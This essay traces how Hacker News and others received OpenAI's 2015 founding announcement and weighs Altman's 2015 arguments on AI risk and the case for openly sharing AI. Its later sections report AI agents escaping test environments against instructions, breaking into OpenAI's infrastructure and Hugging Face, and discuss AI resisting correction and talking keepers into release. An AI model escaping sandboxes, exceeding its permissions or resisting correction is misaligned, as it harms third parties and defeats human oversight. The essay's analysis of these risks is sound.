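# How Hacker News received OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015

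## The announcement and the two Hacker News discussions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on Friday, 11 December 2015, in a short post titled "Introducing OpenAI". It had $1 billion in pledges from technology investors and firms. The same day, programmers and startup founders discussed the plan in two long threads on Hacker News, an online forum owned by the investment firm Y Combinator. Sam Altman, who led Y Combinator, co-chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX.

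The commenters had only a plan to judge, because OpenAI had not yet begun work. Altman had argued in two blog posts early that year that AI more capable than people could be dangerous. He and Musk now proposed that sharing AI widely would make it safer, and that a nonprofit could develop it free of commercial motives. The group officially started in early January 2016, a few weeks after the announcement, as OpenAI (2025) recalled on its tenth anniversary.

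### What OpenAI said it was

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the post together with "the OpenAI team". They described OpenAI as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" that would try to steer AI towards the good of all people, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Conn (2015) reprinted the post in full that day in *OpenAI Announced*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

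Brockman and Sutskever began with the history of the field. Early researchers had expected to learn how to build general intelligence by making a machine that could play chess, but they got a program that searched through a huge number of moves and could do nothing else. Deep learning had recently produced outstanding results in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. It lets a programmer design one flexible architecture and use data to shape it to the task, where older methods needed a new algorithm for each problem. Brockman and Sutskever expected the remaining limits to keep disappearing until, in the extreme case, machines matched people at virtually every intellectual task. They gave no date, and argued that because nobody could predict one, a leading laboratory should already be in place that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

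The post discusses danger only briefly. It says that how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly" is as hard to imagine as how much good it could do, but it does not explain what building it correctly would involve.

The announcement has since lost the word "safely". In the version that Conn reprinted, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the same wording at the time. On the company's website, the post by OpenAI (2015) now ends that sentence at "as possible". The Hacker News commenters were therefore replying to a slightly more cautious sentence than the one now on the page.

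The announcement also promised less openness than people tend to remember. It said OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. This left room for exceptions, and the post did not commit OpenAI to releasing trained models. Altman went much further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the online magazine Backchannel published the same day. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on a widely read blog, reproduces the exchange. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, and said the result would be open source and usable by everyone, instead of perhaps only by Google. People who adapted the work would not have to share their versions, but "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". Commenters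 who had read only the announcement were therefore assessing a rather different promise from those who had read only the interview.

### The people and the money

Sutskever, until then a deep-learning researcher at Google, became research director. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. The other founding members were Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Durk Kingma, Trevor Blackwell, Pamela Vagata and Vicki Cheung. The five advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Alan Kay.

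Brockman said in the founders' Reddit question session, excerpted by Futurism, that the group grew out of one-to-one conversations across the industry, which became a plan for an organisation at a dinner in Palo Alto in the summer of 2015. Brockman then worked full-time on assembling the team. OpenAI launched during the week of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Montreal, the field's main technical meeting, so many of the people it most wanted to reach were in one building.

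The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian software company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's research arm. They had "committed" $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Levy's introduction, preserved in a blog's copy of *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), says the donors would pay over a long period. Readers could therefore know on the first day that the $1 billion was a pledge.

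### A forum that belonged to the chairman's firm

Hacker News is a site where any registered user can submit a link and other users can vote for it. Each vote adds a point, and the site's software weighs points against age to choose the thirty links on the front page, so a story must keep getting votes to stay near the top. Each link has its own discussion page, where users comment on the story and reply to one another. Users can vote on comments too, but only a comment's author can see its score, so outsiders can see how popular a story was but not how many points any single opinion about it received.

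Y Combinator buys small stakes in very young companies, advises their founders, and runs Hacker News, which many of those founders, their employees and would-be applicants read. Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company* (2015) identified Altman as the firm's president, and two others involved in OpenAI, Livingston and Blackwell, had helped to found Y Combinator. Altman told Fortune (2015) that he would work to make data from Y Combinator's startups available to OpenAI's researchers, alongside data from Tesla. Some of the people reading the threads presumably worked at these companies.

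This did not stop users from criticising OpenAI, at least in the long run. In the discussion under manveerc's *OpenAI Grove* (2025), a link to an OpenAI programme posted almost ten years later, one user complained that nearly every top-level comment was negative, and asked why a forum run by "basically the pseudo-parent of OpenAI" should be so hostile. Another user wondered whether that might be a good thing.

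### The size and tone of the threads

Karpathy (2025) reconstructed the day's front page in *HN Time Capsule*, published for the tenth anniversary. "Introducing OpenAI" is first, with 1,107 points and 376 comments, and the Levy interview is second, with 344 points and 171 comments. Together they received about a quarter of all the points on the page. The merger of the chemical giants Dow and DuPont got 200 points, and a story about a machine-learning method that rivalled human abilities got 157. Even OpenAI rarely drew that much interest later on. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* lists OpenAI's most popular post of 2016, the launch of the software platform Universe, at 1,021 points and the runner-up at 353.

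The announcement's lead was smaller in comments than in points. A question-and-answer session with an immigration lawyer drew 310 comments that day, and an article on Volkswagen's engineers and the emissions scandal drew 293. Those stories received roughly one point per comment, and a report on laws backing Uber's view of its drivers as contractors received more comments than points. The OpenAI announcement had almost three points per comment. That ratio is consistent with many people being glad to see the story, or at least thinking it important, without feeling a need to argue about it. This is weak evidence, since people may upvote a story because they think it matters, not because they approve of it. Still, the 2025 thread with all the negative comments had nearly as many comments (165) as points (178).

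Two participants in a parallel conversation on another forum gave second-hand descriptions of what people wrote on Hacker News. One had posted a comment on Hacker News asking whether "AI for everyone" would be a good thing at all, and a reader there had found it thoughtful enough to look up who wrote it. The other was irritated that, judging by the Hacker News comments, people did not think they needed any expertise in AI safety to hold strong opinions about it. Both were writing among people who already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, so they would have noticed naivety on that subject before anything else. Their remarks do establish that the argument about safety and sharing had started on the first day, among programmers in general as well as specialists.

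Outside Hacker News, the research team made the strongest impression. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked for years on how to keep very capable AI under control, was running its winter fundraiser when OpenAI launched with a billion dollars in pledges. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) still called the launch the biggest news of the day and praised the "top-notch machine learning experts" on the staff. Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who would join OpenAI in 2024, wrote "I really feel like we are watching history in the making", according to Fast Company's *OpenAI turns 10 today. Where will it be in another decade?* (2025). MIT Technology Review was less enthusiastic. Its reporter had spent the week at the Montreal conference, where most of the technical papers gave little reason to fear for humanity, and thought that matching even a toddler's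 intelligence would take much more than deep learning.

### Grading the commenters ten years later

In December 2025, Karpathy tried to find out which Hacker News users had predicted the future accurately. He had come across a link to the forum's front page from exactly ten years before, and was grading the old comments in his head when he thought a language model might do it better. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes his method. With help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, he took about three hours to build a program that downloaded the thirty front-page stories for each day of December 2015, along with their full comment threads, and sent each story and its thread to OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 Thinking. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58.

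In every query, the model was instructed to summarise the article and the discussion, research what had since happened to the topic, and name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments. It was also to note anything else of interest, grade individual users from A+ to F, and score the whole thread from 0 to 10 for how interesting it looked in hindsight. "Introducing OpenAI" received a 10, the only one on that day's page, and the Levy interview received a 9.

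Karpathy then ranked users by their average grade for the month. His formula, like the one IMDb uses for its film charts, pulls the scores of users with few grades towards the middle, so that a few lucky grades cannot put someone first. In the *Hall of Fame* (Karpathy, 2025), for example, the fourth-placed user has one A+ and three As. Those grades would average at least 4 on the usual scale, but the user's score is 3.64.

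This is useful for finding comments worth rereading, since few people will read 930 old threads themselves. The grades are much less reliable. Hacker News users who looked up their own entries objected that the model had graded remarks that were not predictions, and the ranking supports their objection. One A went to an account of how an American general stripped the gun turrets from his bombers in the Second World War. One B+ came with the comment "not especially predictive", and a C went to someone who had made "no visible prediction". Karpathy agreed that the model graded comments too highly for simply being good. He had also noticed that it recognised well-known usernames, and that their reputations seemed to affect the grades.

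The grades would have other problems even if the model had picked out only real forecasts. They ignore difficulty, so a user who correctly repeated what everyone believed can score as well as one who alone was right. The model graded each of the 930 threads in a single query, so the results don't show how much the grades would change on a second run. An opinion about the long-term effects of AI may also deserve a different grade in 2035 than in 2025.

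The OpenAI threads raise an obvious conflict of interest, because a founding member of OpenAI had used OpenAI's model to judge people who had praised or doubted the company. But favouritism is hard to find in the model's retrospective on the launch, where it would matter most. GPT-5.1 wrote that the promise of an open nonprofit with shared patents now read almost like "an alternate timeline". It also described OpenAI as a "capped-profit" company, a structure that OpenAI had given up in October 2025. Since the model could be out of date even about its own maker, its one-line verdicts on commenters need checking against their comments.

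The ranking helps little with that task here. The verdicts for 11 December 2015 among its ten highest-ranked users concern the encryption in the messaging app Telegram, memory management in programming languages, and the Dow–DuPont merger, but not OpenAI.

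## Altman's 2015 case for fearing machine intelligence

Nine months before Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI, Altman had described the dangers of AI far more bluntly than they did in the announcement. He argued in two posts on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his term for AI more capable than people, could wipe out humanity, and that governments should regulate its development. He had planned to write only about regulation, but people who read his drafts made it clear that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

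The two posts came out around the beginning of March 2015. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on 6 March that the post on regulation had appeared that week. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator’s Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*, published the same day as that post, dates the other one to the week before, which means late February. Altman had promised readers the second post "tomorrow", so it was a few days late.

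In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts, "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded its rival Anthropic. The others were Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Patrick Collison of Stripe; Paul Buchheit and Geoff Ralston of Y Combinator; and Matt Bush. Altman therefore had help from some people who knew the existing arguments about AI risk well.

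### The danger of an indifferent machine

Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of ...". He ranked threats by how complete the destruction could be, not by how likely it was. He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more likely to happen but would probably leave survivors, while SMI could kill every human in the universe. He added that people already feared viruses.

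Altman thought an SMI could destroy people without being evil. He thought it more likely that it would be indifferent to them and destroy them while pursuing some other goal, since most goals, "if you think about them long enough", could use resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, when we bear the bacteria no ill will but don't want them to interfere with our plans. He considered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best treatment of the subject he had seen.

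Altman then connected this to how programmers build AI, which is usually by giving a system a "fitness function", a measure of success for it to maximise. He expected that someone would eventually tell a program to survive and reproduce. Even if nobody did, survival would help with many other goals, because a program that has stopped running cannot achieve anything. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had also learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, so a program with a harmless-looking goal could still behave harmfully.

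The argument makes the danger plausible but has gaps. Even if resources would be useful to a machine, whether it would take them from people depends on how single-mindedly it pursues its goal, how much power it has, and whether its makers managed to limit it. Altman wrote little about any of these in part 1, but he still said that surviving SMI "may not be possible". One of his four favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe, was that biological life always builds machines that wipe it out. He had to add that the machines then hide for some reason, since otherwise we might expect to see them.

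### Why progress might look slow and then go vertical

Altman described progress in machine intelligence as a "double exponential function". An ordinary exponential can run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, doubling at each step. In a double exponential, the exponent grows exponentially, so the series can run 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The two look similar at first, but then the double exponential grows much faster. This is why Altman thought development might seem slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", leaving people little time to react.

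He gave two reasons to expect such a curve. People were improving programs and computers exponentially, and software that could improve itself would also do so exponentially. But multiplying two exponentials only gives a steeper exponential. A double exponential requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, as it might if better software were also better at improving software. Altman called this recursive self-improvement "a powerful force", but he assumed it would happen and did not show how. He also allowed that the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

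All this made him reluctant to give a date. In part 2 he wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away", but in part 1 he had said it was hard to have strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years off. For readers who wanted to guess, he suggested starting from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and an average of five firings per neuron per second, which gives about 500 trillion signals a second. The largest supercomputers of 2015 could already match that rate if imitating each signal took only one operation. It may take far more, but on these figures computing speed was not obviously the main obstacle.

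The algorithms were harder to judge. Neural networks could caption photographs of complex scenes, and programs that learned by trial and error, with access only to the screen and the controls, could beat people at video games the programs had never seen. Both results had exceeded Altman's expectations, and he was surprised that most people were so unimpressed. Unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, had gone less well, though he thought it was probably critical to matching human intelligence.

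### What Altman wanted governments to do

Altman generally believed that governments regulated technology too much, but he made an exception "when the survival of humanity is in question". He worried that people might deliberately use machine intelligence to cause havoc in financial markets or air traffic control, or that a superhuman machine intelligence might act unpredictably without anyone intending harm. He admitted that his proposals were not nearly specific enough and said he wanted to start a conversation.

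Governments would first look around the world for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to reveal how they worked. In the United States this would take a new agency, because Altman thought the government had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years, presumably a reference to the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013.

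Altman suggested that beyond "a certain checkpoint", regulators could require developers to work only on computers without a network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link, and he cited the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a confined AI talks its keeper into letting it out. Even these safeguards, he wrote, would need a huge amount of research, "almost entirely separate" from the work then being done to make AI more capable.

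His rules for the first SMI were the most ambitious part of the plan. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly, a rule he took from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. It should detect any other SMI under development but do nothing more about it, so people would have to respond. Otherwise it should have no effect on the world. Limiting the first SMI to detection avoids giving a machine the power to attack its rivals, but if a second SMI improved as suddenly as Altman feared, a warning might not help much. Someone would also have to turn "harm to humanity" into instructions that a machine would follow. Making a very capable AI do what its makers intend is known as the control problem, and Altman said that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules.

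Altman also wanted governments to provide "lots of funding" for research groups that complied with the rules, especially those working on safety. He expected private funders to encourage compliance too, since most venture firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. He thought SMI was more likely to come from a well-funded group of very smart people, probably with American companies involved in some way, than from a lone genius in a garage who could ignore the rules.

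Finally, Altman thought governments should work out how people and SMI could live together in the long run. The most optimistic version he saw was some kind of merger between humans and machines, but he thought nobody had to settle that yet. SMI might also solve many of humanity's serious problems, or help people upload themselves into computers and live forever, but he did not consider a good outcome "the default case".

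### How readers responded

Journalists treated Altman as the latest famous technologist to worry about AI. VentureBeat connected his post to recent remarks by Musk and Bill Gates, and Dataconomy used the word "bandwagon" in its headline.

Shortly before Altman published his two posts on machine intelligence, people who already feared advanced AI had found him too mild. In an essay on jobs and inequality, he had called it "astonishing" that there were no serious efforts to counter the threats from AI and synthetic biology. A forum post about that essay, *YC President Sam Altman The Software Revolution*, welcomed the mainstream attention to AI safety but complained that Altman focused on the "mundane" risks of job losses and concentrated power, and that his strategy seemed inadequate. His two later posts addressed the larger danger of advanced AI.

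A participant in another discussion later in 2015 described the pair as "very controversial among readers". One person there thought the safeguards sounded sensible. Another passed on the argument that regulation would give an advantage to whoever was willing to skirt the rules, and suggested that AI researchers set up their own regulatory bodies and ask governments to give them power. Altman had already answered a related worry, that rules in the United States would let another country get there first. He argued that American companies had so much talent and such a head start that they would keep their lead despite a little regulation. His answer did not cover American companies that skirted the rules, and he was relying on investors' fear of the law to deter them.

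### From regulation in March to OpenAI in December

The December announcement shared Altman's concern about both accidents and deliberate misuse, which Brockman and Sutskever covered with the phrase "built or used incorrectly". They also agreed with him that nobody could predict when advanced machine intelligence would arrive, and that it mattered who built it first. Altman had wanted regulation to "speed up the good guys", and OpenAI meant to be one of them.

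The plan no longer involved governments, however, and the announcement contained no precautions apart from the word "safely". Brockman and Sutskever did not call for a regulator, inspections, or a checkpoint beyond which special safeguards would apply, and they did not promise the separate programme of safety research that Altman had wanted to start immediately.

The two plans also differ over secrecy. In March, Altman said that companies should not have to disclose their methods. He cited SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, as a precedent for classifying privately developed knowledge that puts many lives at risk. By December he was co-chairing OpenAI, which favoured publication.

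The hardest parts to reconcile are Altman's rules for the first SMI and OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely. Altman had wanted the first SMI to watch for others and otherwise have no effect on the world. OpenAI wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", which means it has to act for people, and a single SMI cannot do both. Altman told Levy that the sharing would extend to AI beyond human intelligence, so the conflict can't be resolved by saying that the sharing was only for the weaker systems that would come before SMI.

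The rest of the March plan could have coexisted with OpenAI. Governments could supervise an open nonprofit like any other laboratory, and Altman could start a laboratory without waiting for them to act. But he does not seem to have explained the change, and the announcement does not mention his earlier proposals. He told Levy that many AIs would be better at stopping an occasional bad actor than a single AI far more powerful than everything else. That is a reason to share AI, but not to drop regulation. Years later, a forum commenter guessed, reasonably, that because the regulation had never come, Altman had decided to develop the technology before someone else did.

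OpenAI returned to the idea of a checkpoint in a 2023 statement on superintelligence. Its leaders proposed regulating the most powerful systems while leaving companies and open-source projects free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold".

### The case against worrying

Altman criticized people who dismissed SMI. In part 2, he wrote that some were "almost proud" of their belief that silicon would never replicate the algorithms in their neurons. Others agreed that SMI would be very dangerous but thought it would never arrive or was definitely very far off, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking" in part 1.

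In a later short post, *Technology predictions*, Altman mocked people who dismissed superhuman machine intelligence. He listed failed predictions about technology, such as a British government adviser's verdict in 1956 that space travel was "utter bilge", and ended with "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015". The list shows his attitude better than it supports his case. He warned that some of the quotations were probably apocryphal, and he chose only predictions that failed, so the list can't show how often people are right to call an idea ridiculous. One entry even weakens his case, because it was too optimistic about a technology: "many otherwise smart people" had said in 2013 that Bitcoin would definitely reach $10,000 by the end of 2014.

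The sceptics had better reasons than the list suggests. The field's past successes, like the chess programs, had been narrow. Altman conceded that in forty years the field had made "little progress" on the really hard parts, such as learning and creativity. He also conceded that basic search with a lot of computing power had worked better than expected. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that image recognition would be another dead end, and MIT Technology Review's reporter had similar doubts about deep learning in December.

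Altman replied that people kept changing the standard for AI. In an earlier post titled "AI", he had complained that once computers could play chess or fly aeroplanes, we decided that those things "weren't really that hard in the first place", though he admitted that none of these systems felt like a computer that could think like a human. In 2015 he added that general intelligence might emerge from a small number of simple algorithms with enough computing power. He argued that human brains do not look very different from chimpanzee brains, and that our own intelligence might be "a bunch of cheap tricks". If so, AI could look like a set of cheap tricks until shortly before it overtook us. Altman acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that "we could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." His argument is a good reply to anyone who was certain that SMI was far away, but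 it does not show that SMI was near.

Others thought a distant danger should wait because the world already had urgent problems. Altman answered that there was a lot of work to do before SMI arrived. He was calmer by December, when he told Levy that "the science fiction stuff" was years off and that he was not worried about it in the short term.

People can also expect very capable AI and still reject the extinction story. One essayist, whose piece Hacker News users discussed in later years, called the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions", and found something unpleasant in AI alarmism as a cultural phenomenon. Altman's story does require a machine to pursue its goal without limit, improve itself quickly, and act in the physical world without people's help, which Altman himself thought was still somewhat far away. One Hacker News user objected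 that the essayist treated everyone alarmed about AI as a believer in Bostrom's kind of superintelligence. The user considered this unfair and even dangerous, since people can have other reasons to worry about AI.

### "Not soon" and "not dangerous" at the end of 2026

The sceptics who said that very capable AI would not come soon now look wrong. AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody can still say that the field has made little progress on learning. Whether SMI itself has arrived depends on the definition, and Altman never gave a precise one. Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes a 2025 essay in which Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. His own earlier estimate, "probably still decades away", now looks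 too long as well.

Altman's warning that AI could cause human extinction is much harder to test, because nobody would survive to confirm it. Smaller failures can at least show whether machines behave as he expected. *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (Luke, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked their way out of isolated test environments against their instructions. They took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face. The incident fits Altman's warning that programs pursue their goals in ways nobody predicted, and it is strong evidence against the view that AI would do only what people told it to, though it was far less serious than extinction.

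Luke also had Anthropic's Claude compare early writings on AI risk with what had happened by the summer of 2026. This method shares some of the weaknesses of Karpathy's grading, since a language model again judged who had been right. Claude mainly concluded that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the first people to warn about superhuman AI, had been both the most prescient and the most wrong of the early writers.

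## Whether sharing AI widely would make it safer

People who agreed with Altman that advanced AI was dangerous could still disagree about whether everyone should have it. Altman and Musk told Levy that everyone should, as a way to reduce the danger. Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a few, and said that "probably many is good".

### The founders' argument

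Neither man set out a complete argument, but their answers to Levy, which Slate Star Codex quotes at length, fit together roughly like this:

1. AI will probably surpass human intelligence, and OpenAI's own work may do so.
2. If only one such AI exists, nothing can counteract it when it "goes off the rails" or when a malicious person gets hold of it.
3. Most people are good, and together they already contain the people who are not.
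4. If everyone can use AI, most AIs will work for good people, and those AIs will stop "the occasional bad actors".
5. Many AIs, freely available, are therefore safer than one.

Levy asked Musk and Altman whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used OpenAI's work. Musk called this an excellent question that they had "debated quite a bit". Altman did not deny that Dr. Evil would get the technology, but he expected everyone else's AIs to contain him. He thought the world would be in a much worse place if Dr. Evil had the only powerful AI.

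Altman seems to have believed that sharing AI widely would make it safer. In June 2015 he wrote privately to Musk that AI for "individual empowerment" seemed the safest version of the future. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own posts.

But the argument covers only two extremes, a world where everyone has AI and one where a single AI is a billion times more powerful than anything else. Several companies could also build comparable systems and keep one another in check without publishing anything, so preferring many AIs to one doesn't by itself justify giving AI to everyone.

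The AIs would also have to be roughly equal in capability. Two people with the same program do not have the same power if one owns a laptop and the other a data centre. Brockman included this condition when he drafted replies for a fact-checker at Wired in March 2016, writing that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

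The comparison with ordinary crime is also weaker than it looks. Good people outnumber criminals, but they also rely on police and courts, and most criminals can do only limited damage before someone stops them. The dispute was about whether that would still be true of a criminal with a superhuman AI.

### When "safely" came and went

The founders' drafts had no safety condition. On 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman an opening summary saying OpenAI's philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". Altman's revision kept almost the same phrase. The published post added the word "safely", a late change that made the statement more cautious.

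The removal of "safely" is harder to date. MIT Technology Review still found the word on OpenAI's website on 12 December. Slate Star Codex quoted the sentence without it on 17 December. OpenAI may have changed the wording within a week of the launch, or the blogger may have trimmed the end himself, since his quotation joins two passages with an ellipsis. OpenAI still dates the page 11 December 2015 and does not mention an edit.

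The change may have been only an attempt to tidy an awkward sentence. OpenAI's tax filings show more clearly how its commitments were changing. Fortune (2026) reviewed them and found that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI wanted AI's "benefits" to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". This is a much weaker promise than distributing AI itself, because a company can share the benefits of a drug without publishing how to make it. The filings also included the word "safe" and a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The programmer Simon Willison, who reviewed the same filings, noted that OpenAI cut part of the statement in 2018.

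### Doubts from the first days

The Hacker News user who questioned "AI for everyone" shared a link on another forum to the comment but did not repeat its reasoning there. The objections and replies below come from that forum, not from Hacker News.

One participant argued that anyone with a capable AI could ask it how to make chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems. Some attacks may have no defence, and where a defence exists, it usually takes far more resources than the attack. A bomber, for instance, can pick the building with the weakest protection.

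This is a serious problem for the founders even if they were right that most people are good. If only one user in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, a billion users would include a thousand such people. Everyone else's AIs would have to stop all of them, and because an attacker needs to succeed only once, outnumbering them would not help much.

Others on the forum doubted that the defenders would know whom to stop. The victims of an atomic bomb know that someone has bombed them, but a superhuman AI might arrange a disaster that looked natural or looked like someone else's doing. One participant pointed out that whoever had the most processors would have the largest "AI farm", so sharing the software would still leave power unequal.

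Some commenters defended the founders. One thought it reasonable to doubt that AI would suddenly leap far beyond people, and said that if it didn't, many slightly superhuman AIs would probably be better than one. Another saw the point of open source as "distributed oversight", meaning that many outsiders can inspect the work. The same commenter expected OpenAI to choose a licence that would let it stop publishing if openness looked unwise in two decades.

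A third reply pointed out that this defence assumes at least some of the AIs would be safe. If making an AI share human values is much harder than making it intelligent, a large group of AIs built at about the same time might all be unsafe. They might cooperate with one another, but that would not help people.

Outside the forum, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was delighted by the launch. In a blog post titled *OpenAI*, he called it "heartening" that the founders considered open source the best practical route to safety, as he and a co-author had argued a few years earlier. He had also criticised Bostrom's case for developing AI in secret and under heavy regulation. Goertzel had a personal interest, since he had co-founded the open-source AI project OpenCog and hoped OpenAI might one day put resources into it.

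### The careful developer and the careless one

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, published the most thorough criticism six days after the launch. He thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger, because he expected that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligence. He would "declare victory" if anyone could, even Dr. Evil.

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two developers in a race. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and put him so far ahead that he could take his time.

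Openness removes that lead. If Dr. Good works out the principles of AI and publishes them, but holds off building a superintelligence until he has tested it, Dr. Amoral can download the results and start the machine at once. The most careless developer then sets the pace for everyone. Alexander compared this to fearing that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, and therefore sending every household instructions for making a bomb from car parts that would destroy a hemisphere if assembled wrongly.

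*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later essay, adds that OpenAI's mere existence could make an arms race with Google's laboratory DeepMind more likely. In 2015, though, one forum participant had praised the founders for trying to avoid a race. Both effects are possible, because rivals have less reason to race for knowledge that will soon be public, but a new competitor with a billion dollars in pledges gives them a reason to hurry.

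### Two assumptions about takeoff and control

Alexander said his argument depended on both a hard takeoff (a jump from weak to superhuman AI too fast for people to react) and an unsolved control problem.

His main evidence for a hard takeoff was evolution. It took some twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspected that the difficult design work came well before human-level intelligence, and that a programmer who had built something as clever as a cow could reach human level mostly by simulating more neurons. Simulating ten times as many again might then produce superintelligence.

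The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it first appears. People went from spears to nuclear weapons largely by accumulating knowledge, with much the same brains, so the speed of that change is little evidence of how quickly a better brain produces results. Adding neurons also takes computing power. OpenAI (2024) recalled that its leaders realised in early 2017 that human-level AI would take "vast quantities of compute". This limits how many careless developers could build such an AI from published plans. It also weakens the founders' case for sharing AI widely, because most of the well-meaning people who were supposed to contain a malicious developer could not afford the computers.

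Alexander illustrated the problem of control with Google Maps, which still occasionally suggests driving off a cliff even though a huge number of people test it every day. Google can quietly fix that, but Alexander argued that an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being fixed, just as people would fight off aliens who claimed to have created us and wanted to correct a mistake in our values. Tests on a system as intelligent as a cow would not show whether a superhuman one could be controlled, he argued, because the superhuman one would have many more ways to cause trouble.

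If AI improves gradually but nobody has solved the control problem, Alexander's conclusion becomes much less certain. Developers would see weaker systems misbehave and could learn from them, and openness would let more people look for the faults. But the makers of a faulty model cannot recall it once others have copied it. In the Google Maps example, the dangerous version would stay on thousands of computers whose owners might never install the fix.

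If people can control AI but takeoff is sudden, the founders' argument still fails. An obedient superintelligence would give its first user enormous power before anyone else's AI could respond. Alexander accepted that in this case "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", and thought that was a reason not to give him the research.

Alexander conceded that the founders' plan makes the most sense when progress is gradual and control is easy, but even then he thought the benefits were small. He pointed out that competitors had overtaken Microsoft, which once looked like an unstoppable monopoly, and that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. He was willing to shrug at the prospect of Google taking over the world, since it was not on the same scale as human extinction. This is the least convincing part of his essay, at least for anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship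 would be nearly as bad as extinction, because governments can restrain a company only while they are stronger than it is.

The world since 2015 has looked most like the mixed case, with gradual progress and imperfect control. AI took years to get from writing passable paragraphs to proving new theorems. That has given people time to study weaker systems, though it does not rule out a sudden jump later. OpenAI had strong reasons to control the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but keeping the model private was not enough to control them.

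### The founders' private limits

Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI would have some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed one to Musk four weeks earlier, in an email of 20 November. He wrote that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk objected to other parts of the plan but did not comment on this one. In June, Altman had expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what to withhold, and had planned to release a letter on regulation once the laboratory had started.

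His promise to Levy to share everything therefore went far beyond the plan he had discussed in private. Alexander and other readers who took him at his word were criticising a policy the founders did not fully intend to follow.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within an hour. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he fairly summarised the argument as being that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous" with a huge amount of hardware.

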